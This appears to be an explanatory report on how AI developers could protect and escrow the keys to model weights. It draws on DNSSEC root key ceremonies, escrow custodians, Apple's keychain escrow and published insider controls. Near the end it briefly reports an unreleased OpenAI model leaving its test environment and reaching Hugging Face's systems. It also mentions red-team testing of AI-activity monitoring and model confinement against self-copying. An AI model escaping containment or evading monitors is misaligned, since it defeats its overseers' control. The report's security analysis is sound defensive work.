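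### A ceremony from start to finish

PTI uses the KSK at events it calls ceremonies, usually four times a year. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 58* records an ordinary one, which began at 1 p.m. on 16 July 2025 in El Segundo, California. Its only objective was to sign Verisign's keys for the last quarter of the year. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS November 2020* (2020), an earlier edition of the practice statement, explains how the signing works. Together with the current rules, it gives this sequence:

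1. Before the ceremony, Verisign sends PTI a request containing the public keys it plans to use.
2. The ceremony administrator and the internal witness open the safe room together.
3. Two safe security controllers open the safes.
4. At least three crypto officers unlock their deposit boxes and take out their credentials.
5. The officers insert the credentials into the HSM one at a time. Enough of them must stay in the room for as long as the HSM is active.
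6. Staff confirm the hash of Verisign's request by telephone or another separate channel. They carry the request to the signing computer on removable media, because that computer has no network connection.
7. The HSM signs the lists of keys for the quarter, and staff shut it down.
8. Staff send the signed lists to Verisign, which checks them against the public KSK.
9. The administrator copies the logs to at least two portable media and stores one of them off site. IANA publishes the audit footage and an archive of the live broadcast.

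The HSM signs nine lists, one for each ten-day period in the quarter. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so consecutive signatures overlap. Verisign can publish the lists in turn without asking PTI to use the KSK again.

PTI must hold each ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter begins. For Ceremony 58, it kept the following day free in case of problems. An independent accounting firm audits the whole operation every year.

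### What changed with the new HSMs

PTI began introducing a new type of HSM, made by Thales, in April 2024. With the older devices, it kept encrypted backups of the KSK on smartcards, and five of the seven recovery shareholders could rebuild the key that decrypted the backups. It now keeps backups of the newer KSK on backup HSMs. PTI calls the key that protects these backups the domain key, but it is unrelated to Windows domains.

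Rebuilding the domain key still takes five of seven people, but PTI is now less clear about who they are. In 2020, only recovery shareholders could rebuild the key that protected the backups. The 2025 edition assigns the domain key to "Recovery Key Share Holders or Crypto Officers", although another passage still names only recovery shareholders as keepers of the shares. IANA's policy requires only that the shares go to unaffiliated outsiders. *Thales Luna Credentials questions*, a post on an ICANN mailing list, also reports being unable to find what had replaced the old recovery cards.

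If crypto officers do hold these shares, the same seven people could both activate the KSK and recover it, so PTI would have lost some of the separation between daily use and recovery. To recover the key, five of them would still have to agree, and they would need three staff members to reach the backups.

PTI has also relaxed its hardware requirement. In 2020, it used HSMs certified to level 4, the highest level of the US government's standard for such devices, but it now accepts level 3.

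### Where the arrangement is weak

Once a year, PTI asks each holder of a recovery share to prove that they still have it. This doesn't show that the share still works, or that five people could reach a facility quickly. PTI says it regularly tests its disaster plans, and it reissued the recovery cards in April 2024. But none of the ceremony agendas that IANA lists from late 2012 onwards mentions recovering the KSK from the outsiders' shares.

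Three missing shareholders would block a recovery. Obser and Pels (2025), in *DNSSEC Key Restore*, consider this risk particularly hard to manage in small and medium-sized teams. PTI is safer than the IACR's election trustees because it has several HSMs and can issue new shares as long as one HSM still works. It would lose the KSK only if all its HSMs and the recovery route failed together.

PTI also has a plan for losing the key. It would discover the loss no later than the next ceremony, when Verisign would still have at least 33 days of signed lists. PTI would create a new key within 48 hours and give resolver operators at least 30 days to install it. Any resolver without the new key would then stop working. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) counts the theft of equipment as both a compromise and a loss, because a thief could gain the key just as PTI lost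 it.

In February 2020, a safe lock failed in El Segundo, and PTI had to postpone Ceremony 40 for a few days while it got the safe open. The ceremony took place on 16 February, 45 days before Verisign needed the signatures. The failure would have been far more serious if the signatures had been needed that afternoon.

When the COVID-19 pandemic made travel harder, PTI signed for three calendar quarters at once instead of one, first in April 2020 and again in February 2021. The practice statement allows this when PTI has reason to doubt that it can hold later ceremonies, but both PTI and Verisign must consent.

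ICANN acknowledges that the pandemic also forced people to attend remotely, so someone else must have opened the absent officers' boxes and handled their credentials. PTI permits departures from its procedures in a disaster if management consents and staff document them, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) has a section on absent crypto officers. The outside officers could still watch and object, but for a time they had less physical control over the key. An AI developer's custodians could face similar pressure to hand over their credentials in an emergency.

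Both facilities that hold the root signing key are in the United States, one in California and the other in the east. The distance between them protects the key from a local disaster but not from the US government, which could reach both sites. Crypto officers from other countries could stop the signing by refusing to attend, but they could not prevent anyone from seizing the HSMs and the credentials stored with them.

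### Replacing the key in October 2026

PTI has replaced the KSK only twice. The first change took place in October 2018, a year late, because of what ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018) describes as confusing signals from the root server system. PTI's rules in 2020 called for another replacement after five years of use, but it came after eight, partly because of the pandemic. PTI had generated a replacement in April 2023 but never put it into service, because the move to new HSMs required another key.

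PTI generated that key, KSK-2024, in April 2024. IANA's *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024) made it available to software vendors that July, more than two years before its first use. It appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025, in lists signed with the old key. Resolvers that update automatically had to detect it there for 30 days before trusting it. Before the change, ICANN found that more than 95% of resolvers reporting their status had adopted it.

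The change took place at 14:00 UTC on 11 October 2026, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. Four days later, ICANN announced that it had completed the change as planned and was assessing reports that some systems had been affected.

The German newsletter Domain Brief knew of no major disruption from the root zone's key change, but its article *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes two problems. An administrator of older Ubuntu mail servers reported that the servers could no longer look up signed domains, which left e-mails undelivered. The owner of an ASUS router found that its firmware recognised only the old key.

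PTI plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. In April, it plans to delete that key and generate the next KSK, using a different signature algorithm.

The change went well, but PTI still had the old key and could wait until nearly everyone was ready. An AI developer that lets others build its public key into their products should expect some of those products to keep the old key for years, even if it announces the replacement carefully.

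### Which of a developer's keys could bear a ceremony?

The KSK suits a ceremony because PTI uses it on a schedule, in public, to sign a short list that changes little. An AI developer releases models and software often, prepares them in private and sometimes has to fix a flaw within hours. If three outsiders had to travel to a safe before each release, the developer would soon want to bypass them. The outsiders would also struggle to judge what they were approving, because they could confirm that a hash matched the intended model but not that the model was safe.

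PTI and Verisign avoid this problem by dividing the work. Verisign signs changes to the root zone every day with its own key, and PTI's ceremonies only approve that key. A developer could do the same by holding a ceremony for the root keys that authorize its model-signing keys, or for the key of its own certification authority. The outsiders would approve a list of public keys, which contains no secrets, so the developer could broadcast the event without revealing an unreleased model.

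The developer could also have the outsiders approve several months of signing keys in advance, as PTI does. If each approval lasted about three weeks, a stolen signing key would soon stop being useful for new releases. Three weeks is still a long time for a thief to be able to sign models, so the developer would need a faster way to revoke a key between ceremonies.

A ceremony could also work for the recovery key for stored model weights, because the developer should rarely need the key and could usually wait a day or two for it while existing servers kept running. The custodians should keep their shares outside the developer's buildings, as PTI's recovery shareholders do. They should also regularly rehearse a full recovery with a test model, instead of only confirming that they have their shares.

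A ceremony would not work for everyday keys for signing models, apps or tokens, because the developer uses them too often. The developer rarely needs an emergency credential for the systems that run models, but may need it within minutes, and a ceremony might take too long.

Servers need the weights whenever they start, so routine decryption could not wait for a ceremony either. Outsiders take part in both ordinary use and recovery of the KSK, but for stored weights they could control only the recovery route. An administrator who could change the rules for routine decryption could therefore decrypt the weights without them.

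## Who could act as the separate custodian?

An AI developer could entrust a recovery key to a separate department, its cloud provider, a commercial escrow firm, an independent non-profit or auditor, or a government body. The custodians that could respond fastest tend to be the easiest for the developer's managers to pressure, while the others are often slower or have interests of their own. A developer would therefore do better to divide the key among several custodians than to give any one of them a full copy.

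### Five possible custodians

The table covers a recovery key for stored model weights, because escrow is most useful there. Its entries are based on ordinary contracts, and a particular contract or law could change any entry.

| Custodian | Who can dismiss it or stop its pay | Who can sue or compel it | Likely response time | Could it use a full copy of the key alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate department | The developer's executives | Executives can give it orders, and courts can compel the company | Hours | Yes, if its staff can reach the encrypted weights |
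| Cloud provider | The developer, though moving to another provider could take months | The developer can sue, and courts can compel it | Minutes to hours | Yes, if it also stores the encrypted weights |
| Commercial escrow firm | The developer | The developer can sue, and courts can compel it | Hours to days | Only if it obtains the encrypted weights |
| Non-profit or auditor | The developer can end the contract, but not dismiss its leaders | The developer can sue, and courts can compel it | A day or more | Only if it obtains the encrypted weights |
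| Government body | Its own government | Its own government can compel it, but a developer may find it hard to sue | Hours to weeks | Yes, if it can seize or demand the encrypted weights |

A legal or internal audit department could review a request quickly and cheaply. It would stop an engineer from recovering the key alone, but not a chief executive who could replace anyone who refused. An intruder who took over the company's login system might also gain access to the accounts of both the department and the team it was meant to check.

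A cloud provider has staff on duty at all hours. But if it already stores the encrypted weights, giving it the key would put the key and the weights in the same place, as happens in a Windows domain that uses Credential Roaming. Some of the largest cloud providers also develop AI models that compete with their customers'.

An escrow firm normally has no copy of the weights, but it depends on the developer's fees, so it may hesitate to refuse the executive who signs its contract. Suing the firm might recover little. CertiPath's key recovery policy for companies that issue certificates (2013) lets an escrow operator disclaim liability for the misuse of a key it released according to the rules. It also states that the operator is not a fiduciary, meaning someone legally bound to put the customer's interests first. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997) warned in *The Risks of Key Recovery,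 Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* that a custodian could go bankrupt or be bought by a competitor while it could still decrypt its customers' data.

A non-profit might be more willing to refuse an improper request, especially if the developer had paid several years' fees in advance, but it would probably have fewer staff and take longer to respond. An auditor would have a conflict of interest if it both held the key and audited the escrow, so the developer would need a different firm for each job.

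A government agency offers the strongest protection against the developer's managers, because they could not dismiss it. But the government might want the model for military or intelligence work, and could order the agency to hand over the key. It might also be able to get the encrypted weights from the developer or its cloud provider.

Whoever the custodian is, the developer should not let one executive replace them at short notice, because that executive could then remove a custodian who refused a request. The contract could require board approval and a notice period for any replacement.

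The developer could also combine candidates. It could split the key between its staff and outsiders, with an escrow firm, a non-profit and a government body sharing the outside half under a 2-of-3 rule. Recovery would then still work if one of the three failed. But if all three were in the same country, that country's courts could compel them all.

### The case against escrow

Abelson and colleagues wrote their 1997 report because the US and other governments wanted encryption products to include a recovery route for law enforcement. The eleven authors included Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, and Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA.

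They argued that any such route gives attackers a new target. A custodian keeps many customers' keys in one place, and an attacker who stole just one of the custodian's own keys might be able to unlock them all. Under the government proposals, each encrypted file or message would also have to identify where its recovery information was kept, which would show attackers where to look.

The custodian's staff are a new group of insiders. Abelson and colleagues expected that some would abuse their position for money or ideology, or because someone was blackmailing them. They added that a whole company or government might do the same, and gave the example of a police agency using its recovery powers to help its own country's businesses.

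Complexity was another concern. For each request, a custodian would have to confirm the requester's identity and the court order, find the right key, send it securely and keep a record. US rules at the time gave it two hours to do all this, day or night, which left little time to question a suspicious request. Someone who stole an official's signing key could forge requests for many other keys.

Custodians would need trained staff around the clock. Splitting each key between two custodians would reduce the risk of theft but at least double the cost, because a share is usually as large as the whole key and each custodian needs its own secure operation.

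Many of the same authors returned to the subject in 2015. Officials in the US, the UK and other countries were again asking for access to encrypted data, according to Conner-Simons's *Whether "backdoor" or "front-door," government access imperils your data, experts say* (2015). *Keys Under Doormats* by Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) described requiring such access as "mandating insecurity" in its subtitle.

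### Clipper's two custodians

The US government proposed split custody in 1993 for the Clipper chip, which encrypted communications but let law enforcement decrypt them. Each chip had its own key, and two agencies would each hold one part of it, so neither could decrypt anything alone.

Researchers soon found flaws in Clipper, including several discovered in 1994 by Matt Blaze, who later co-wrote the 1997 report. In that report, he and his colleagues did not blame incompetence, since the National Security Agency had designed the system and may have had more cryptographic expertise than anyone else. They concluded that secure encryption is already hard to build and that adding a recovery route makes it much harder. The government eventually abandoned Clipper (Abelson et al., 2015).

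Splitting each key between two government agencies would have made it harder for a corrupt official at one agency to misuse a key. It offered much less protection against the government, because both agencies were part of it. An AI developer that gave key shares to two of its own departments would have the same problem.

### How much of the objection applies to a developer?

The 1997 report was mainly about government access, and it described the government's requirements as "almost completely incompatible" with those of businesses. Police wanted to recover everyone's keys secretly and quickly, including the keys to phone calls. A business only needs to recover keys to stored data that it cannot reproduce. It seldom needs them urgently and has no reason to hide the recovery from the key's owner.

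An AI developer's escrow would avoid much of the complexity the paper warns about. The paper considers millions of users and more than 17,000 US law enforcement agencies that might request keys. A developer might have a few dozen important keys and a handful of people allowed to request them, and it could usually wait while a custodian checked a request.

The objections about new targets and new insiders still apply, because a second route to the data creates both, no matter who it is for. A custodian that served several AI developers would be an especially attractive target. Dividing the key reduces this risk but does not remove it.

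Abelson and colleagues thought businesses could usually handle recovery locally, because a supervisor would recognise the person asking and know whether the request made sense. They also thought good supervision and unencrypted backups were a better safeguard than a central recovery system against a disgruntled employee who refused to decrypt important files.

That advice suits ordinary business files better than model weights. An unencrypted backup of the weights would defeat the purpose of encrypting them. Local recovery also requires trusting the supervisor, but a developer worried about insider risk wants protection even from a dishonest supervisor. An outside custodian can provide that protection, but with the added risks.

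The paper finds no such benefit for signing keys and states that recovering a lost one is "simply never required". It does not discuss trust anchors, the main exception.

### Who can get a key out of escrow?

A custodian needs rules for deciding which requests to accept. CertiPath's current certificate policy (2025) sets such rules for organisations whose certification authorities recognise one another's certificates. It requires members that issue encryption certificates to escrow the matching private keys, and forbids them to escrow private signature keys under any circumstances. That ban is stricter than NIST's condition that the owner control any backup.

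The 2013 and 2025 policies describe much the same process:

1. Someone asks for a key. The requester can be the key's owner, a person whom the owner's organisation has authorised, or a law enforcement officer with a court order.
2. An official checks the requester's identity, either as strictly as for a new certificate or through a valid digital signature. The official also confirms that the requester has authority to recover that particular key, and consults managers or lawyers if necessary.
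3. At least two recovery agents act together to extract the key from the escrow database.
4. The agents send the encrypted key and the information needed to decrypt it through separate channels. If the requester collects the key in person, one agent hands over the encrypted key and another the means of decrypting it.
5. The requester acknowledges receipt. The 2013 policy also has them sign a promise to use the key only for the stated purpose and to destroy or return it afterwards.

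Under the 2013 policy, the database logs each request, its source, the time, what the system did and whether it succeeded. If logging fails, the affected part of the system must stop working until someone repairs it. Officials keep their evidence of the requester's identity and authority, including copies of any court order. An audit administrator reviews the logs at least once a month and compares a sample of successful recoveries with the original requests and the agents' records. That comparison, which has no equivalent in the Windows log, could expose a recovery that nobody had requested.

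The agents cannot help run the database or audit their own work. CertiPath also requires a yearly audit by someone independent of the system's operators.

Key owners can recover their own keys without involving agents. The system must try to notify the owner whenever someone attempts this, and must refuse the request if it has no way to contact them. If an administrator reset Dana's password and tried to recover her key this way, Dana should at least receive a message.

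An AI developer would need to change some of these rules. During a forensic investigation, CertiPath lets a single agent control both the recovered key and the means of decrypting it. If the key protected model weights, this exception would again let one person use it alone.

The policy also prohibits agents from telling a key's owner that someone else has recovered the key. Secrecy makes sense if the owner is an employee under investigation, but Abelson and colleagues regarded the owner's vigilance as the first defence against misuse. A developer's custodian should notify several people whenever it receives a request, including some who do not report to the requester. CertiPath warns, however, that the law may sometimes force a custodian to release a key without telling the organisation it belongs to.

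### Custodians that cannot read what they hold

Apple acts as a custodian for people who store their passwords in iCloud Keychain. According to *Secure iCloud Keychain recovery*, Apple keeps an escrowed copy that it cannot read, so that someone who loses their only device can still recover their passwords.

The user's device encrypts the keychain and then wraps the keychain's keys in two layers of encryption. One layer depends on a code that the user knows, such as the device passcode. The other uses the public key of a cluster of HSMs at Apple. Opening the escrow record therefore takes both the user's code and the HSMs.

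To recover the keychain, the user logs in to their iCloud account, answers a text message and enters their iCloud security code. Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain* explains that the device proves to the hardware security modules (HSMs) that the user knows the code without sending it to Apple. Each HSM in the cluster independently checks that the user has not made too many attempts. If the check passes on a majority of them, the cluster removes its layer of encryption and sends the record to the device, which uses it to decrypt the keychain.

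A short code is safe enough because the number of attempts is limited. A computer that could freely test all million possible six-digit codes would soon find the right one, but the HSMs allow only ten attempts and then destroy the record. If the user chose the code at random, a thief who managed to reach the stage of entering codes would have a one in 100,000 chance of guessing it.

Apple's staff would be a risk if they could raise that limit. The limit is in the HSMs' firmware, and Apple reports that it has destroyed the cards needed to change it. If someone tampers with the firmware or tries to extract the private key, the cluster deletes the key. Apple then tells the affected users that their escrow records are gone, and they can create new ones.

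Customers largely have to take Apple's word that it destroyed every card. *Does Apple's Cloud Key Vault Answer the Key Escrow Question?* (CircleID, 2016) accepted that Apple had valid business reasons for the design but considered it a serious risk. The article argued that a successful break-in would show that backup copies of keys are too dangerous to keep.

An AI developer could ask a custodian for a similar arrangement, in which the developer wraps its recovery key with both its own code and the public key of the custodian's HSMs. Because the custodian would not know the code, it could not read the key even if it were dishonest, and a court could not make it reveal the code. Outsiders could watch the custodian destroy the administrative cards, much as they watch the DNS root key ceremonies.

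The developer would have to divide the code among several employees, because anyone who knew all of it and could log in to the escrow account could recover the key alone. It would also have to reconsider the ten-attempt limit. An Apple user who reaches the limit may still have the keychain on another device, but a developer that had already lost its main key could lose its model if a malicious employee entered ten wrong codes. Adding a second custodian, or locking the record instead of destroying it, would reduce that danger.

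### When a custodian loses the key

Prime Trust, a Nevada company, was one of the largest cryptocurrency custodians. At its peak, it and its affiliates held more than $3.8 billion in cryptocurrency and ordinary money. Anyone who loses the only private key to a cryptocurrency wallet can no longer spend what is in it.

According to *In re Prime Core Technologies Inc*, a July 2025 opinion from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, Prime created several wallets in 2018 and began moving its customers' assets to a new system in 2019. By early 2020, it thought it had finished. In January 2021, it mistakenly gave customers deposit addresses for one of the old wallets, and some of them sent cryptocurrency there. When a customer asked to withdraw a large amount of ether in December 2021, Prime discovered that it could not open the old wallet.

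Prime had engraved the wallet's recovery phrases on steel, which should survive a fire, but it lost the engraved pieces. 404 Media's *'The Wallet Event'* quotes a bankruptcy filing in which Prime said it had spent about $76.4 million buying ether to cover customers' withdrawals. The wallet's contents were worth $38.9 million in August 2023. Prime did not tell its customers or regulators about the problem until months after discovering it.

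Nevada's financial regulator ordered Prime to stop accepting deposits in June 2023. The regulator announced that Prime had failed to safeguard the assets in its custody and had breached its duties to its clients (Williams, 2023, *Nevada Financial Institutions Division Statement Regarding Prime Trust LLC*). The company filed for bankruptcy that August.

Neither regulation nor Prime's commercial interest in keeping its customers' assets safe prevented the loss. If Prime had tried to open the old wallet before giving out its addresses, it might have found the problem before customers sent anything there. A developer's custodians need regular tests for the same reason. They should also have to report a missing share immediately, while enough shares remain to issue new ones.

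Prime's customers also had trouble recovering the currency the company still held. The court ruled that this currency belonged to the bankrupt companies' estates, to be shared among creditors, because Prime had mixed customers' money with its own so thoroughly that nobody could trace it. The treatment of assets in custody was still in dispute a year later, when SIFMA's *Prime Core Technologies, Inc* (2026) listed a brief on the issue from several financial industry groups.

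The ruling was about mixed money, so it does not settle who would control a customer's encryption key if an escrow firm failed. But the developer might have to negotiate with a court-appointed administrator it had never vetted. The developer would be safer if it could replace the key shares without the failed custodian's help. Once the other holders had destroyed their old shares, the share left in the bankrupt firm's safe would be useless.

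## What do AI developers do about insiders now, and what would escrow add?

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that an employee needs someone else's approval to reach model weights. Neither appears to have published an escrow arrangement for its own keys. Escrow would mainly protect them against losing a key. It would protect them much less against employees who misuse access they already have, and the controls for that problem don't need a custodian.

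### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic has given the most detail. In 2023, it argued that every system used to develop, train or run a frontier model should have "two-party control", like a vault that opens only when two people use two keys. Nobody would have permanent access to the most important systems.

Anthropic's policy page (2026) records its October 2024 plans for controlling access to model weights. An employee who wanted access would have to give a reason, confirm the request on a hardware device and get another employee's approval. The access would be temporary and no broader than the task required. Anthropic also planned to plant fake model weights in its systems to help detect intruders.

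By February 2026, approval by a second employee was one of ten security controls that Anthropic listed in a report on the risks of its models. Several of the others also make misuse by an insider harder:

- Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to systems that contain weights.
- Staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour.
- Sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations, even if the credentials are valid.
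- Logs from across the company go to one place, where software looks for unusual activity.
- Limits on outgoing data make copying the weights slower and easier to notice.

Limits on outgoing data protect weights much better than they protect keys. At a limit of 10 megabytes per second, copying a model's weights would take more than two days if they took up two terabytes. A 256-bit key that decrypts them is only 32 bytes, so an employee who could read the key could copy it by hand.

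Anthropic also says that people review most of the significant code for developing models and running infrastructure, but only some research code, before it enters the company's shared codebases.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 31 August, describes a company-wide security effort that began in April. Anthropic had reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems containing weights or customer data, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. It did not say how many accounts still had permanent access.

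In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. Such records could help establish who used a key and why, which Microsoft could not do after the Storm-0558 theft.

### The insiders Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic's protections follow a standard it calls ASL-3. The standard covers "unsophisticated insiders" and most attackers who don't work for a government, but it excludes sophisticated insiders.

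Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has permanent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. A researcher with no particular hacking skill would count if their job allowed them to request access. These are the employees an escrow quorum would most need to prevent from acting alone.

Until May 2025, the exception in Anthropic's policy explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people working under a government's influence. A revision on 14 May extended it to all sophisticated insiders. That month, Anthropic listed two-party authorisation among the new measures in its report on implementing ASL-3. The rule still applies to people with access to the weights, but Anthropic does not claim it would stop a determined insider.

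The exception still applied in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second risk report, says Anthropic thinks no frontier developer can yet defend against sophisticated insiders and the most capable government hackers.

An online critic has questioned whether Anthropic meets even the narrower standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic promised to resist corporate espionage teams, which would include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three companies offer Claude models through their clouds.

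Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends much stronger controls for all AI developers once AI can automate the work of large research teams. These would include restrictions and monitoring for every employee "up to and including the company's CEO". But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations alone.

### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI has said less. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) reported "significant investments" in protecting its research systems and unreleased weights from insiders, but did not list the measures.

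In a more specific 2024 account of its research infrastructure, OpenAI described an internal service called AccessManager, which sends each access request to the people authorised to approve it. Access to storage containing model weights requires more than one approval, and access to sensitive resources expires after a set time.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework's security measures include encrypting unreleased weights.

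Encryption does not determine who controls the keys. For other safeguards, OpenAI follows its *Preparedness Framework*, under which an internal group recommends what a model needs, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. A board committee oversees their decisions. If OpenAI applied the same arrangement to key recovery, that committee would be the main check on an executive who wanted a key.

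### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights gives outsiders a way to compare developers. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that the report identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five security levels. Each level describes the attackers a system should be able to stop.

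*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, quotes the definitions of the top three:

| Level | What the system could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates or insider threats |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions |

The commentary estimates that frontier developers are at roughly SL3. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, since SL3 should stop insiders and Anthropic does not claim to stop those with access to the weights. A developer can meet different levels in different areas. Anthropic allows only approved software to run on employees' devices, which the commentary counts as an SL4 measure, but it limits outgoing data through its network, while SL4 calls for limits built into the hardware.

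Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels in its Frontier Safety Framework. The September 2025 version recommends security at about SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for those that could automate it. These recommendations don't show how many Google employees can reach the weights or who must approve their requests.

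SL5 may require developers to isolate their most sensitive systems from other networks. Anthropic has been testing how it would work under "extreme security practices", though it does not describe the project as an attempt to reach SL5. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much working in them would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had done less work on physical security.

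Isolation would make it harder for an employee to send out a key or a model. It would also complicate escrow, because the custodians would need a safe way to get a recovered key into the isolated system. They might have to bring it in person, as PTI's staff do with the files they sign at a DNS root key ceremony.

### What outsiders have checked

Most public information about insider controls comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic says it has tried to align its security programme broadly with standards that include SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. In a SOC 2 Type 2 audit, an independent accountant tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. But a company can follow a standard without being audited, and an audit may not cover every control over model weights.

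According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a staff member from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI activity. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. This test is better evidence than a list of controls, but it covered monitoring, not the approval of access to weights.

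Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, has been able to request an external review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers.

Anthropic may withhold exceptions to the controls it describes. It removed some text about second-employee approval from the February report, citing public safety, and removed caveats about six of the ten controls from the August report without identifying them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether some employees can bypass the approval rule. Redaction may keep useful details from hackers, but it offers less protection against insiders because Anthropic gives every full-time employee the full version of its security roadmap.

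OpenAI has also faced criticism over disclosure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called for external audits, or at least the results of tests by hired attackers, and said OpenAI had declined to share security incidents. OpenAI has since published accounts of the two incidents that forced it to replace its app-signing certificates.

Neither company appears to have disclosed how often approvers refuse requests for access to weights, or whether an executive can overrule them. Readers would learn more about insider risk from that information than from a longer list of security products.

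### What the EU and California require

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter requires each signatory to state which attackers its security should withstand, and these must include insiders.

Signatories agree to run background checks on people who could gain access to unreleased weights and to train staff to recognise and report insider threats. They also agree to confine models to reduce the risk of a model copying itself out of the company's systems.

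The same chapter calls for encrypting stored weights and keeping the keys in a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip built into a computer. If the chip had the only copy of the keys, a broken computer could make the weights unreadable, as could happen with a key kept only in an enclave's memory. The chapter's security measures don't include a plan for recovering a lost key.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to Anthropic's account of its compliance. Large developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". The law therefore covers insiders, but each developer chooses its own measures.

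A developer that breaks its published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to TensorFeed, an AI news site. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but as passed, it counts unauthorised access to weights as one only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A developer might not have to report an employee who copied a model, or the key to one, if nobody had yet been hurt as a result.

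*OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked lawmakers in August for stronger cybersecurity rules and for monitoring of models during training. In July, one of the company's unreleased models had left its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

### Controlling what runs instead of who holds the key

Google has a different way to limit insiders. Its staff run software through a system called Borg, which assigns programs to machines in its data centres. Before Borg starts a program, another system called Binary Authorization for Borg checks where the program came from. Google's public documentation describes a process like this:

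1. An engineer proposes a change to the code, and another engineer reviews it.
2. A central system builds the program from the reviewed code and creates a signed record of what went into it.
3. The team responsible for each service sets a policy on what code the service may run.
4. When someone tries to start the program, Binary Authorization compares the record with the policy. It can block a program that doesn't comply, or let it run and raise an alert.

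Google introduced this check partly to prevent one engineer from running unreviewed code that could read users' data. Even an engineer with every password needed to start a program couldn't run it without a review. Staff can override the check in an emergency, but doing so creates a record for others to examine.

Escrow controls who can obtain a key, whereas Binary Authorization controls what software can run, including software that uses keys. An AI developer could combine this kind of check with the key management service in Anthropic and Pattern Labs' design, which releases the weight-encryption key only to a secure enclave running authorised code. If a second engineer had to review the code before anyone could authorise it, one engineer alone could not write and run a program that decrypted the weights and sent them elsewhere.

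The same idea can protect the model itself. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends signing each saved version of a model during development and checking the signatures at every stage. If an insider swapped the approved weights for a tampered version, that version would fail the next check.

These checks depend on the reviewer, who could miss a harmful change or conspire with the engineer who made it. A check that covers only program code could also miss a change to the text instructions that guide a model, so those instructions need the same protection.

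### The change to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that day, someone had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic.

xAI called the change an unauthorised modification and said that whoever made it had circumvented the company's review process for prompts. It did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

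A similar problem had occurred in February, when users found that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had made the change without asking for approval.

Escrow would not have stopped either change, because xAI hadn't lost a key and nobody needed a custodian's help to edit the prompt. A system that blocked unreviewed prompts from loading could have stopped both, as long as the person making the change could not also turn off the check.

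Publishing the prompts lets outsiders look for strange instructions, but they still have to trust that Grok uses the published version. xAI could have an outside auditor check the published prompts against the ones Grok actually uses.

### Testing escrow against six situations

The table covers a key that decrypts stored model weights. It assumes the developer has divided a recovery key among several holders and nobody has a complete copy.

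| Situation | What escrow does | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| The only keyholder leaves or dies | Helps, if the shares still work | A second keyholder and regular recovery tests |
| An employee copies a working key | Nothing | Hardware that uses the key without revealing it |
| An employee misuses a valid release process | Nothing | Independent review and a check before release |
| Two holders collude | Adds risk if two shares are enough | A larger quorum, with holders from different organisations |
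| An executive pressures the holders | Helps only if outsiders must take part | Board approval to replace a custodian or change the rules |
| Someone stages an emergency | Adds risk | Independent confirmation, warnings to others and a delay |

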